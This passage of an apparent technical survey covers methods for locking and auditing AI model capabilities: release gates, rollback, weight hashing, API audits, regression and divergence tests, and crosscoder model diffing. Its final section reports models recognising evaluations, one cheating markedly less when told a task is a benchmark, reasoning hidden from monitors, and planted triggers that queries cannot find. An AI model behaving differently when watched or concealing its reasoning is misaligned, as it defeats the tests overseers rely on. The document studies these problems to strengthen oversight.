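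So far, this kind of separation seems to need labels. Roland and colleagues describe an attempt to create modules without labels by rewarding a network for forming clusters of weights that don't interact. This produced smaller circuits, but the clusters did not become more specialised by task. Many large models contain a learned router that sends each token to a few "expert" blocks, but these routers don't reliably sort tokens by subject either.

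A developer can label a virology paper fairly easily, but labelling text for honesty is much harder. A passage that demonstrates honesty also teaches a model many other things. The boundaries may also reduce performance by more than a company will accept. They are hard to add during fine-tuning because pretraining has already fixed most of the network's internal structure.

Boundaries between separate calls to a model are easier to enforce. In Scholak's proposed design, each skill declares what it accepts, what it returns and which outside systems it may use. If a skill extracts irregular tables from a PDF and the next one expects uniform tables, a checker rejects the plan before it runs. The PDF skill can read files but can't write to the database. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so they provide a real interface and some isolation. The rules don't check whether the numbers in a correctly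 formatted table are right. If all the skills run on the same model, one fine-tuning update could change them all.

### Auditing a capability as if it were code

An auditor of a payment program can trace every reference to an account balance and prove that only two functions change it, even for inputs nobody has tested. The equivalent for a model would be proving that nothing outside the virology module contributes to answers about viruses, which would require a fairly complete account of how the network works.

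No such account of a large language model exists yet. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had shifted from this goal to work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. The reasons include incidents of misbehaviour that need investigating and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output could miss it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

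A full account may be easier to reach than researchers feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata splits each neuron's activity into a positive half and a negative half. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

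Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) finds the work interesting but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

Even if Cammarata is right that neurons can have clear jobs, it doesn't follow that capabilities have clear boundaries. The essay describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Neurons that come to detect related things in this way could easily serve several capabilities at once. An auditor would still need to know which neurons a capability uses and what else uses them.

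Explanations of single mechanisms also need checking. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The researchers recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. An auditor could start by running the same method on a network of the same design with random weights. If the results look equally convincing, the original explanation is weak evidence of how the trained model works.

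With these precautions, an auditor can show that a particular mechanism exists and that changing it changes certain answers. That may be enough to explain an incident. But there may be other mechanisms, so this evidence can't support a claim that the model lacks a capability or that an update left every other capability unchanged. For those claims, the auditor has to test the model's behaviour, including by trying to restore a removed capability.

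Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, observes that current methods rarely connect an explanation to a remedy. Barez proposes a system in which a doctor, for example, could ask why a model gave certain advice, receive an explanation in medical terms and order a correction. This would bring in people who know the right answer, which most model auditors don't. But each correction would be another update to the model, and the doctor's approval would cover only the advice they had looked at.

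## Release gates and automatic rollback

Every correction to a deployed model produces a new version, and somebody has to decide whether to release it. Software companies often use a release gate, a test that the new version must pass before it replaces the old one. They also keep the old version ready in case the new one passes the test but turns out to be faulty. One research group has tried both methods on individual robot skills.

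### From candidate to active version

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a release pipeline for robot skills such as grasping or placing an object. A new version of a skill starts as a candidate that the robot can't yet use.

| Stage | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Where the version came from, and what access it says it needs | List it as a candidate, without letting it run |
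| Compatibility checks | Declared inputs, outputs and permissions; behaviour in test runs; whether the robot could still recover from a failure | Reject it or send it on for further tests |
| Sandbox | Isolated test tasks, some with noise, delays or missing tools | Whether it is stable enough to receive live inputs |
| Shadow running | Its responses to live inputs, compared with those of the version in use | Whether it behaves differently under real conditions |
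| Activation | All earlier results, and where the robot works | Activate it fully or with conditions, ask a person, or refuse |
| Monitoring | Success rate, warnings, anomalies and human interventions | Continue, restrict it, call a person or roll back |
| Rollback | The fault that monitoring found | Restore the old version, and discard the new one or return it to testing |

Qin and colleagues give the example of a grasping skill whose version 1.3 grips 40% harder than version 1.2 and skips a check that the gripper is aligned. It is faster and succeeds more often, so a gate that tested only speed and success rate would promote it. Each movement also stays within the robot's force limit. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the robot's recovery procedure relied on the alignment check. The compatibility checks compare both anomalies and recovery with the old version, so they would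 hold version 1.3 back.

In shadow running, both versions receive the same inputs, but only the old one's outputs are used. This exposes the new version to real conditions at little risk. However, each later input reflects what the old version did, not what the new one would have done. Shadow running a new chatbot would show how it answers each message, but not how a long conversation with it would go, because the user would be replying to the old version.

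### How the pipeline performed

The researchers tested the pipeline in simulation, on skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill, they made six sound candidates and eight with planted faults. The compatibility checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 sound ones. Loosening the thresholds by 10% halved the number of faults caught, while tightening them by 10% caught every fault without rejecting a sound candidate. Real updates will probably be harder to sort into sound and faulty, because the researchers designed most of the faults to violate something the checks measured, and the sound candidates had nearly perfect scores.

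The main comparison ran for six rounds of upgrades, with 15 repetitions.

| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Every upgrade activated immediately | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a safety rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Immediate activation raised task success by 7.4 points over never upgrading, while the pipeline raised it by 1.9 points, about a quarter as much. These figures don't seem to support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that the pipeline preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. Never upgrading was also as safe as using the pipeline. The 5.5-point gap between the pipeline and immediate activation could be due to chance (p = 0.094), although the researchers think it probably reflects a real loss in task success.

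The 60% mostly reflects how many faulty upgrades the researchers supplied, because immediate activation accepts everything and 57% of the candidate pool was faulty. It does not estimate how often real upgrades are unsafe. Its standard deviation of 49 points is consistent with nine of the 15 repetitions ending with an unsafe activation. Another table in the paper gives 40%, from five repetitions.

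The number of sound upgrades the full pipeline rejected is less clear. The paper reports that the pipeline caught every faulty candidate in a test of three deployment settings, but it also lists "false accept" rates of 54% to 64%. These results contradict each other under the paper's definitions. The accompanying text treats the "false accept" rates as rejection rates, with some sound candidates among those rejected.

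Shadow running caught 40% of the problems found in the sandbox and shadow stages. For example, the sandbox entirely missed skills that retried too often under live timing. The 40% figure excludes problems that both stages missed.

Rollback restored safe operation in 79.8% of cases according to the paper's abstract, or 79.6% according to its results table. The researchers provoked these rollbacks by adding sensor noise, delaying the robot's movements or changing where objects appeared. Restoring the old skill doesn't remove the noise or the delay, which may be why about one attempt in five failed. Qin and colleagues estimate that the success rate would fall to 58% if the pipeline admitted candidates without checking that the robot could recover from their failures.

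A physical robot would probably do worse, because the simulator can reset an arm instantly, while a real arm may be holding something. The main comparison may not have simulated physics, since the paper lists 89 milliseconds for five rounds under all three strategies, but two to five seconds to evaluate one candidate in its physics simulator.

### A gate and a trigger on trained skills

The group's other study, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested a simpler mechanism on skills that a simulated robot had learned. The figures here come from its latest revision. Two arms had to fit a peg into a hole, and each round of training produced a new candidate. In each of four runs, Qin and colleagues replaced three of the 13 candidates with ones damaged by adding random noise to the weights.

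The gate tested the candidate and the version in use on 30 fresh attempts each. It promoted the candidate if the candidate's average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% below that of the version in use. The gate rejected all twelve damaged candidates, which was almost guaranteed because the damage had reduced each one's reward by between 16% and 36%.

The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates. It rejected none in two runs, 40% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Some of these rejections may have been right, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse. The researchers did not establish which candidates were really better.

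In a separate set of runs, the researchers promoted every candidate and relied on an automatic trigger that restored the previous version whenever reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The trigger caught nine of twelve damaged versions and never fired without cause. All three misses came from one run, in which reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all below the 15% threshold.

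To find out where the trigger stops working, the researchers then damaged the final skills by varying amounts, with twelve trials at each level.

| Noise added to the weights | Average fall in reward, lowest and highest of four runs | Times the trigger fired, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None (reward rose by 0.5% to 10.3%) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 |

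A developer who uses this trigger therefore accepts any loss smaller than 15%. The gate has a similar weakness, because it compares each candidate only with the version it would replace. Five consecutive updates that each lost 9% could all pass and leave reward 38% lower than at the start. Also comparing every candidate with a fixed, committed version would prevent this.

The trigger can act only after a bad version is in use, so it works best as a backup to the gate. In the runs with neither, a damaged version lowered reward by 14.5% on average, and further training usually repaired the loss in about one round. The gate avoided that loss but required 60 extra test attempts per round.

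### Missed regressions and rejected improvements

A stricter gate lets through fewer regressions but rejects more improvements. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates, of which 80 would raise the model's true score by 2 points and 20 would lower it by 4. The measured change is noisy, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Condition for promotion | Improvements rejected, out of 80 | Regressions promoted, out of 20 |
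|---|---|---|
| Measured score falls by no more than 4 points | 2 | 10 |
| Measured score falls by no more than 1 point | 13 | 3 |
| Measured score rises at all | 20 | 2 |
| Measured score rises by at least 2 points | 40 | Less than 1 |
| Falls by no more than 1 point, with four times as much testing | 2 | Less than 1 |

A stricter threshold lets through fewer bad updates but rejects more good ones. More testing reduces both errors, because running four times as many trials halves the noise. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error would do. For a robot that works next to people, it is probably better to reject many good updates than to release one bad one, while more risk is acceptable for a photo filter.

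A team can also loosen a gate without noticing by retesting rejected candidates. Under the second rule, a regression has a 16% chance of passing, and retesting rejected candidates once raises that chance to 29%.

Test results can vary widely between training runs of the same system. When Qin and colleagues trained a peg-fitting system three times with different random numbers, its best success rates were 23%, 70% and 73%. A developer who compared two methods using one run of each could easily pick the worse one.

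### A shield that stopped the robot

More testing doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The robot in the skill study also had a shield, software that checks each movement before the robot makes it and changes or blocks unsafe ones. Such a shield is meant to work whichever version of a skill is active. To test it, Qin and colleagues sent the robot unsafe commands. The shield reduced safety violations by 98% to 100% on the five one-arm tasks and by 34.9% on the two-arm task.

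The shield achieved this mostly by stopping the robot. A configuration error had put a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and the shield replaced 75% to 100% of commands with no movement. The researchers had originally scored the shield on violations, blocked actions and speed, and a shield that blocks everything gets a perfect score on the first two. On the two-arm task, the shield monitored only one arm, so 3,973 violations still occurred, compared with 6,099 without the shield.

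The robot completed none of the six tasks with the shield on, but it did little better without it. Without the shield, it failed every attempt at five tasks, four of which used untrained skills, and completed the sixth once in 50 attempts. The share of blocked commands is much clearer evidence of the problem.

Qin and colleagues recommend first checking that a shield permits a sequence of movements known to be good. The same precaution makes sense for a language model's release gate, because a gate that counted only harmful answers would pass a model that refused every request.

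### One skill against four taking turns

A release gate that tests each module alone can miss faults in how the modules work together. The peg-fitting system had four modules, each trained on the whole task, and a clock passed control from one to the next about every 62 steps. Qin and colleagues compared it with a single module that received as much training as the four together. When the robot got the peg into the hole, the peg was still there at the end of the attempt an average of 73.4% of the time with the single module and 2.3% with the four taking turns.

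The clock caused much of this loss by taking control away from a module that had just succeeded. When that module was allowed to keep control, the share of successful insertions that lasted rose from 7% to 57%, with no change to any weights. The rule for switching between modules therefore needs its own version number and release gate.

The result is evidence against one arrangement of modules, not against modules in general. Contrary to the system's documentation, nobody working on it had trained modules on separate parts of the task.

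### What the revision withdraws

An earlier version of the skill study made much stronger claims. It reported that task success rose from 32.4% to 91.3% over 20 rounds, that evolving separate modules worked better than modifying the whole agent, and that the shield blocked every unsafe action. The revision marks the claims about modules and the shield as refuted. In the revised comparison, the modular system had received ten times as much training as the single-policy system, and it performed worse once both received the same amount. Two of the three learning methods the earlier version credited did not run in any experiment the revision reports.

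Qin and colleagues' study of the release pipeline builds on *Learning Without Losing Identity*, which appears to be the earlier version of the skill study. They took from it the version registry, the idea of gated deployment and the measures of behaviour. They also cite it for a rise in task success from 62% to 78% over five rounds, but the earlier version of the skill study gives a rise from 32.4% to 57.6% over its first five.

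The revision does not overturn the pipeline's own results, which come from separate experiments. But it removes the evidence that evolving skills as separate modules improves a robot's performance, which is part of the reason for building such a pipeline. It also reports that the gate and rollback had run only in the script controlling the experiment, not in the robot's own software. The pipeline's runtime safeguards come from a third paper, which the revision does not assess.

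### Gating every change and freezing nothing

The exact guarantees in earlier sections all depend on keeping some weights fixed or within limits. Xie (2026) argues in *SoftModel* that no part of a model, including its layout, needs to be frozen if every change must beat the version in use on fresh data. In Xie's view, freezing protects old abilities by giving up some of the capacity to learn, and a fixed layout limits what the model can become.

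Xie's system keeps a committed version, which serves users, and a working copy, which can train and grow freely. Any new part starts with no effect on the output. Suppose the model computes 2x and gains a unit that computes 3x. The unit enters with a weight of 0, so the output is 2x + 0 × 3x = 2x. Training might later raise that weight to 0.5, which would change the output to 3.5x and could make the model worse.

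The working copy replaces the committed version only if it passes what Xie calls the reality gate. To pass, the copy must score strictly higher than the committed version on the most recent part of a stream of labelled real examples never used for training. If it doesn't, users keep the committed version. This guarantees that no version enters service after scoring below its predecessor on the evidence available at the time.

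That is true by construction, but it is narrower than Xie's statement that the committed model "can only improve or stay". A worse version can win by luck, as two of the 20 regressions do in the third row of the thresholds table above. A higher total can also hide a loss in one subject, for example when the latest 1,000 examples are 900 coding questions and 100 medical ones.

| Version | Coding questions right | Medical questions right | Total |
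|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 720 of 900 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 810 |
| Candidate | 765 of 900 (85%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 825 |

The gate would promote the candidate even though it gets four times as many medical questions wrong. If the latest examples included no medical questions, the gate could not detect the loss. A gate can also miss harms that no score measures, such as sycophancy when OpenAI approved its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

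Because the gate uses recent examples, the newest version isn't necessarily better than the first, even if each version beat the one before it. Version 2 may beat version 1 on February's questions, and version 3 may beat version 2 on March's, while version 3 does worse than version 1 on January's. Xie measures retention partly by how much faster the model relearns old material, so the model may have forgotten that material before relearning it. Such temporary forgetting may be acceptable for a personal assistant, but not for a model that has to recognise a rare emergency.

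The system also assumes a "careless-but-honest" operator. A carelessly trained version can pass the gate only by luck, but the gate doesn't check whether its labels are correct. An operator who labelled harmful answers as correct could get a harmful version promoted, and the promotion would look legitimate in the records. Copying test examples into the training data would also defeat the gate. A company worried about this could have someone other than the operator choose, label and store the test examples.

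Xie registered predictions before running many of the experiments and reports the failures prominently. Several predictions about the value of growth either failed or went untested because the experiment did not create the conditions they needed. In the settings Xie measured, nobody could tell whether extra capacity would help before adopting it. One hypothesis, about how to teach the model, scored two out of five on the original measure. The paper discloses that it counted as supported only after Xie corrected the measure.

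Xie compared the system with elastic weight consolidation, the penalty method, but not with frozen adapters. The system matched or beat the penalty method on three of four tasks, and the penalty method adapted better on the fourth. The models' weights take up only kilobytes, so these results provide little evidence about whether the approach would work for a large language model.

A developer could make the gate much more protective by setting a separate minimum score for each committed capability. In the example above, requiring at least 85% on medical questions would stop the candidate. But every added requirement gives a sound update another chance to fail by bad luck. If each requirement wrongly rejects 2% of sound candidates, and these errors are independent, a gate with 20 requirements rejects about a third of them.

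## Checking that a lock holds

To check a lock, the developer has to show that a committed capability has not changed, whereas a release gate tests whether a new version is good enough to replace the old one. The best evidence is that all the weights behind the capability are the same. If some of them have changed, or if the tester can't see them, the tester has to compare the two versions' outputs or internal activity, which is much more error-prone.

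### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and changing one bit of a 14-gigabyte weight file changes about half of those 256. The developer records the hash of the weights at the commit and computes it again later. If the two hashes match, the files can be treated as identical, because the chance that two different files share a hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, far lower than the error rate of any test of a model's behaviour.

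A hash mismatch is much less informative than a match, because storing the same weights in a different order changes the hash as completely as retraining does. If the capability is in an adapter, the developer also has to record the base model's hash, because an intact adapter behaves differently on a changed base. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, include this dependency among those that no existing tool tracks and enforces.

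A hash alone doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker who can replace the weights may be able to replace the published hash too. The developer can address this with a digital signature, made from the hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact file.

Developers can also sign an attestation, a statement of how they made the file. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that this doesn't work for trained models, because retraining doesn't reproduce the weights bit for bit. If a company signs a statement that a model never trained on customer data, the signature proves that the company made the statement, not that it is true.

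### Testing a remote service

People who use a model over the internet receive only its answers, so they can't hash the weights. The provider can change the model without asking them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users had no older version to select.

Hardware attestation can extend the hash check to a machine the user never sees. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, and that software can hash the model's weights. The processor signs the hashes with that key, and the user compares them with the ones the developer published. The user still has to trust the manufacturer, and the check fails if somebody extracts the key. The user also needs to know that the attested software doesn't pass requests to another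 machine.

Where a service offers no attestation, users can test the text it returns. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem in which the auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer from the service for each prompt, which the auditor ranks among many answers from the trusted copy. If the service runs the stated model, every rank is equally likely, so too many answers near one end are suspicious.

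A dishonest provider could recognise an audit and send those requests to the right model, so audit prompts should look like ordinary traffic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers this evasion and providers that replace only some of the answers at random. An outsider can get a trusted copy of the model only if the weights are public. For a closed model, they can only compare new answers with ones they saved earlier.

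Differences between honest providers also make these tests harder. Two companies can run the same weights with different hidden instructions, repetition penalties or temperatures (temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear), all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for such differences in three steps.

1. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and scores how surprising its tokens are. Suppose a typical answer would have a total surprise of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. An answer with a total of 135 then scores 3.5.
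2. An honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, so the auditor finds the single temperature at which the scores best balance around zero.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings, allowing for chance, the service fails.

Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. A customer who audited that service every week would get three or four false alarms a year. To measure detection, the researchers mixed another model's answers with those of the claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how often an audit of 200 answers detected the mixing.

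| Source of the replaced answers | Short answers, 10% replaced | Short answers, 25% replaced | Ordinary answers, 10% replaced | Ordinary answers, 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier release, run by an outside provider | 33% | 73% | 69% | 98% |
| Earlier release, run by its developer | 42% | 78% | 0% | 7% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Another company's model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

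The earlier release matters most for version control, because a customer who approved one version wants to know whether the service has switched to another. It was also the hardest to detect. The audit missed every 10% replacement, even with 400 ordinary answers from the developer's own platform. The two earlier tests did worse. Adapted versions of both, with thresholds calibrated on the same legitimate settings, missed every 10% replacement in audits of 200 short answers.

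### Comparing outputs item by item

Every useful update changes some outputs, so a test for any difference will flag it. The developer needs to know which outputs changed. Developers usually check this with a regression suite, a fixed set of inputs with known right answers that they run on each version. If the old and new versions both score 90% on 1,000 questions, the new version could still get up to 100 questions wrong that the old one got right.

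| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The update has broken 5% of the items and repaired another 5%, so the average score is unchanged. If the 50 broken items are all about drug interactions, a hospital has lost something important. Counting losses and gains question by question, as Harmon and colleagues do, would reveal the loss.

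Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found this pattern in real updates. They also propose that, before training, the developer write down which inputs the update should affect and publish a hash of that statement, so that nobody can change it afterwards to fit the results. The developer then runs the model from before and after the update on real requests. Every changed decision on an input outside the stated set counts as leakage, even if it is an improvement, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers.

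The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA adapters and compared the versions on about 12,000 questions from eleven fields.

| Update | Decisions changed inside its scope | Decisions changed outside its scope | Share of all changes that fell inside | Net change in accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points |
| Legal questions | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points |
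| File science and technology news under business | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points |

Outside medicine, the medical update improved accuracy slightly but switched 7.7% of answers between right and wrong, correcting about 4.4% and making about 3.3% wrong. The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. Ten fine-tuned models published by others showed the same pattern, with 6% to 14% of decisions changed and accuracy within 1.7 points of the original.

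The news update leaked most because the model had partly learned to choose option C. In the training questions, business was always option C and science and technology was always option D, and more than 80% of the changed decisions outside news moved to C. Shuffling the options during training cut the leakage to 7.9%. A regression suite of only news questions with the options in their original order would have missed the fault.

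Some changes are only noise. Servers process requests in groups, and the grouping affects how the computer rounds its sums. Regrouping the questions changed 0.7% of the unchanged model's decisions. In the example of 1,000 questions, that would account for about 7 of the 100 changes. The noise was far greater in open-ended chat, where regrouping changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unchanged model's responses, and none of the updates could pass a leakage test.

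Usama and Qadir also trained the new version to match the old one's answers on unlabelled questions. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced leakage from the medical, legal and shuffled news updates three- to sevenfold. They could then certify that an update changed at most 5% of the decisions outside its scope by comparing a few hundred to a few thousand answers. On one of the two main models, the extra training removed part of an already small gain in medical accuracy.

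Such a certificate still covers only an average, so a limit of 5% allows an update to change every answer in a subject that makes up 5% of use. The limits also add up, so four updates that each pass at 5% could together change 20% of the decisions outside their declared scopes.

### Divergence on each prompt

A model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it, and a regression suite won't notice. KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts does register such changes. To supplement the Recoverability Factor, which uses the average over all prompts, Konduru defines an Identity Leakage Score for each prompt p:

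ILS(p) = D(original model's output on p, restored model's output on p)

D is the same divergence as before. The tester flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose 999 prompts score 0.0001 and one scores 2. The average is 0.0021, which looks harmless, but a threshold of 0.1 flags the one prompt where the old behaviour has not come back.

The threshold has to be above the noise. Konduru calls a recovery exact when the average divergence is below one millionth. But in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), attaching a new adapter to a 35-billion-weight model changed the log-probability of each token by 0.0034 on average, though it should not have changed the output at all and the researchers had set a limit of 0.001 in advance. A developer can estimate the noise by running the unchanged model twice on the same requests, batched differently each time, and comparing the results.

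Using one divergence threshold for all prompts also doesn't account for how firm each decision is. Usama and Qadir prove that a multiple-choice decision can change only if the divergence on that prompt is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its top two options. If the old model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, the gap is 0.8 and the divergence must reach at least 0.32 before the answer can change. At 52% and 48%, the gap is 0.04 and a divergence of 0.0008 may be enough. A tester who knows the gap and the divergence for each prompt can rule out a changed decision on many prompts and check the rest.

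The average divergence is still a useful warning of leakage. Across 256 fine-tuned variants, its rank correlation with leakage was 0.94, where 1 would mean that ranking the variants by either measure gives the same order. But variants with an average divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 changed anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2% of decisions outside their scope.

### What a clean run of tests allows

Suppose a locked refusal passes every test. The behaviour may still fail occasionally, and a simple calculation shows how often. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

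(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests without a failure are not enough to tell a perfect lock from one that would fail 10,000 times in ten million uses. A single failure in those tests would raise the upper limit on that rate to about 0.16%.

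The 3/n rule assumes the tester chooses n beforehand. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated a similar upper bound after every five tests and stopped as soon as it was low enough. This wrongly certified 33% of updates whose true leakage was exactly at the permitted limit, when the error rate should have been 5%. Retesting a candidate until it passes a release gate causes the same problem. A method designed for continuous checking kept the error rate to 3.3%. To certify leakage below 2%, it needed 172 results without a change, compared with about 150 under the 3/n rule.

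Counting rare failures directly takes a huge number of tests. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to write safer code for comparing secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. The original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures in 2,000 attempts each, so these tests couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to find out.

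A method called ALE uses the difference between the base model and its fine-tuned version to make failures common enough to count. Fine-tuning made some tokens more likely and others less. ALE reverses those changes to recover the base model, then keeps going in the same direction. Suppose that 10% of answers fail four steps beyond the base model, and that each step back toward the fine-tuned model cuts the failure rate tenfold. The base model would then fail once in 100,000 attempts, and the fine-tuned model, one step further, once in a million.

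In tests on 41 failure rates, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 by checking up to about 1,000 answers, plus a scan that needs no checking. A developer who keeps snapshots already has the two versions ALE needs, but has to know which failure to look for and have an automatic way to recognise it. The estimate also assumes that the failure rate keeps falling at the same pace, and the developer can't confirm this without running the many tests the method is meant to avoid.

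### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the tests are all in English, and the model never fails in English. Even thirty million more tests in English would reveal no failures. But if 10% of the model's ten million uses are in other languages and it fails in 2% of those, it will fail 20,000 times.

The tests also have to be independent. If a tester rewrites 100 questions in 30 ways each, the 3,000 results provide less evidence than 3,000 separate questions would. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, they count as only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

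A tester can allow for a moderate mismatch between the test and actual use. Usama and Qadir show that if no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the limit grows by at most a factor of w. With w = 5, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. But no finite w is large enough for inputs that the test left out. Hostile users make this worse because they search for inputs that defeat the lock, and once they find one, it can spread within hours. Certified regions have the same weakness, since their guarantees also depend on a sample of inputs.

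### Comparing the insides of two versions

A change that output tests miss may still be visible inside the model. The simplest check is to give both versions the same text and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If the activations match through layer 12 but differ at layer 13, at least one weight in layer 13 has changed. This comparison locates the change but doesn't show what it does.

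Researchers can try to explain how two models differ by training a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe both models' activations with one list of features. Features are patterns that tend to appear with a particular subject or kind of behaviour. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, taken from the middle layers of two models as they processed the same web pages and chats. The crosscoder could use only about 200 features at a time. A feature that matters in only one of the models may represent a difference between them. To check, the researchers add the feature to a model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

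Two versions of the same model are harder to tell apart than two unrelated models because nearly all their activity is the same. A crosscoder with a limited number of features tends to use them for what the versions share and miss a small change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for differences. The paper tests this method on ten models with known changes, including some that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The method found a feature that explained the change in each of the ten models, while an older method, DSF, did so in six. A standard crosscoder did so in five with 200 features active at a time and in four with 400, so allowing more features didn't help.

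Ten out of ten is a good result, but the researchers knew what they had changed and could recognise the right feature. An auditor of an ordinary update gets a list of candidate features and has to decide which matter. The auditor also needs to know how many such features appear when nothing important has changed. Running the method on two versions that differ only in a harmless update would give some idea.

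A crosscoder can also miss changes completely. If it compares only the middle layers, it won't detect a change that takes effect in later layers. Its features describe only activity that occurred on its training text, so they may never capture behaviour that needs a rare trigger. For a lock, the method is most useful for choosing further tests. If a developer trains a model on nutrition and finds a difference in a feature connected with refusals, they should test refusals again before releasing the model.

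Cryptographic theory sets a firmer limit. Someone who trains a model can plant a behaviour that a person who doesn't know the trigger can't find with any practical number of queries.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests of behaviour assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in use, and this assumption has become harder to make. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in an account of AISI's findings titled *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude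 Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether this awareness affected behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice it made. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

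The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly on one task that tempts a model to cheat. In half of the comparison, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
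| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

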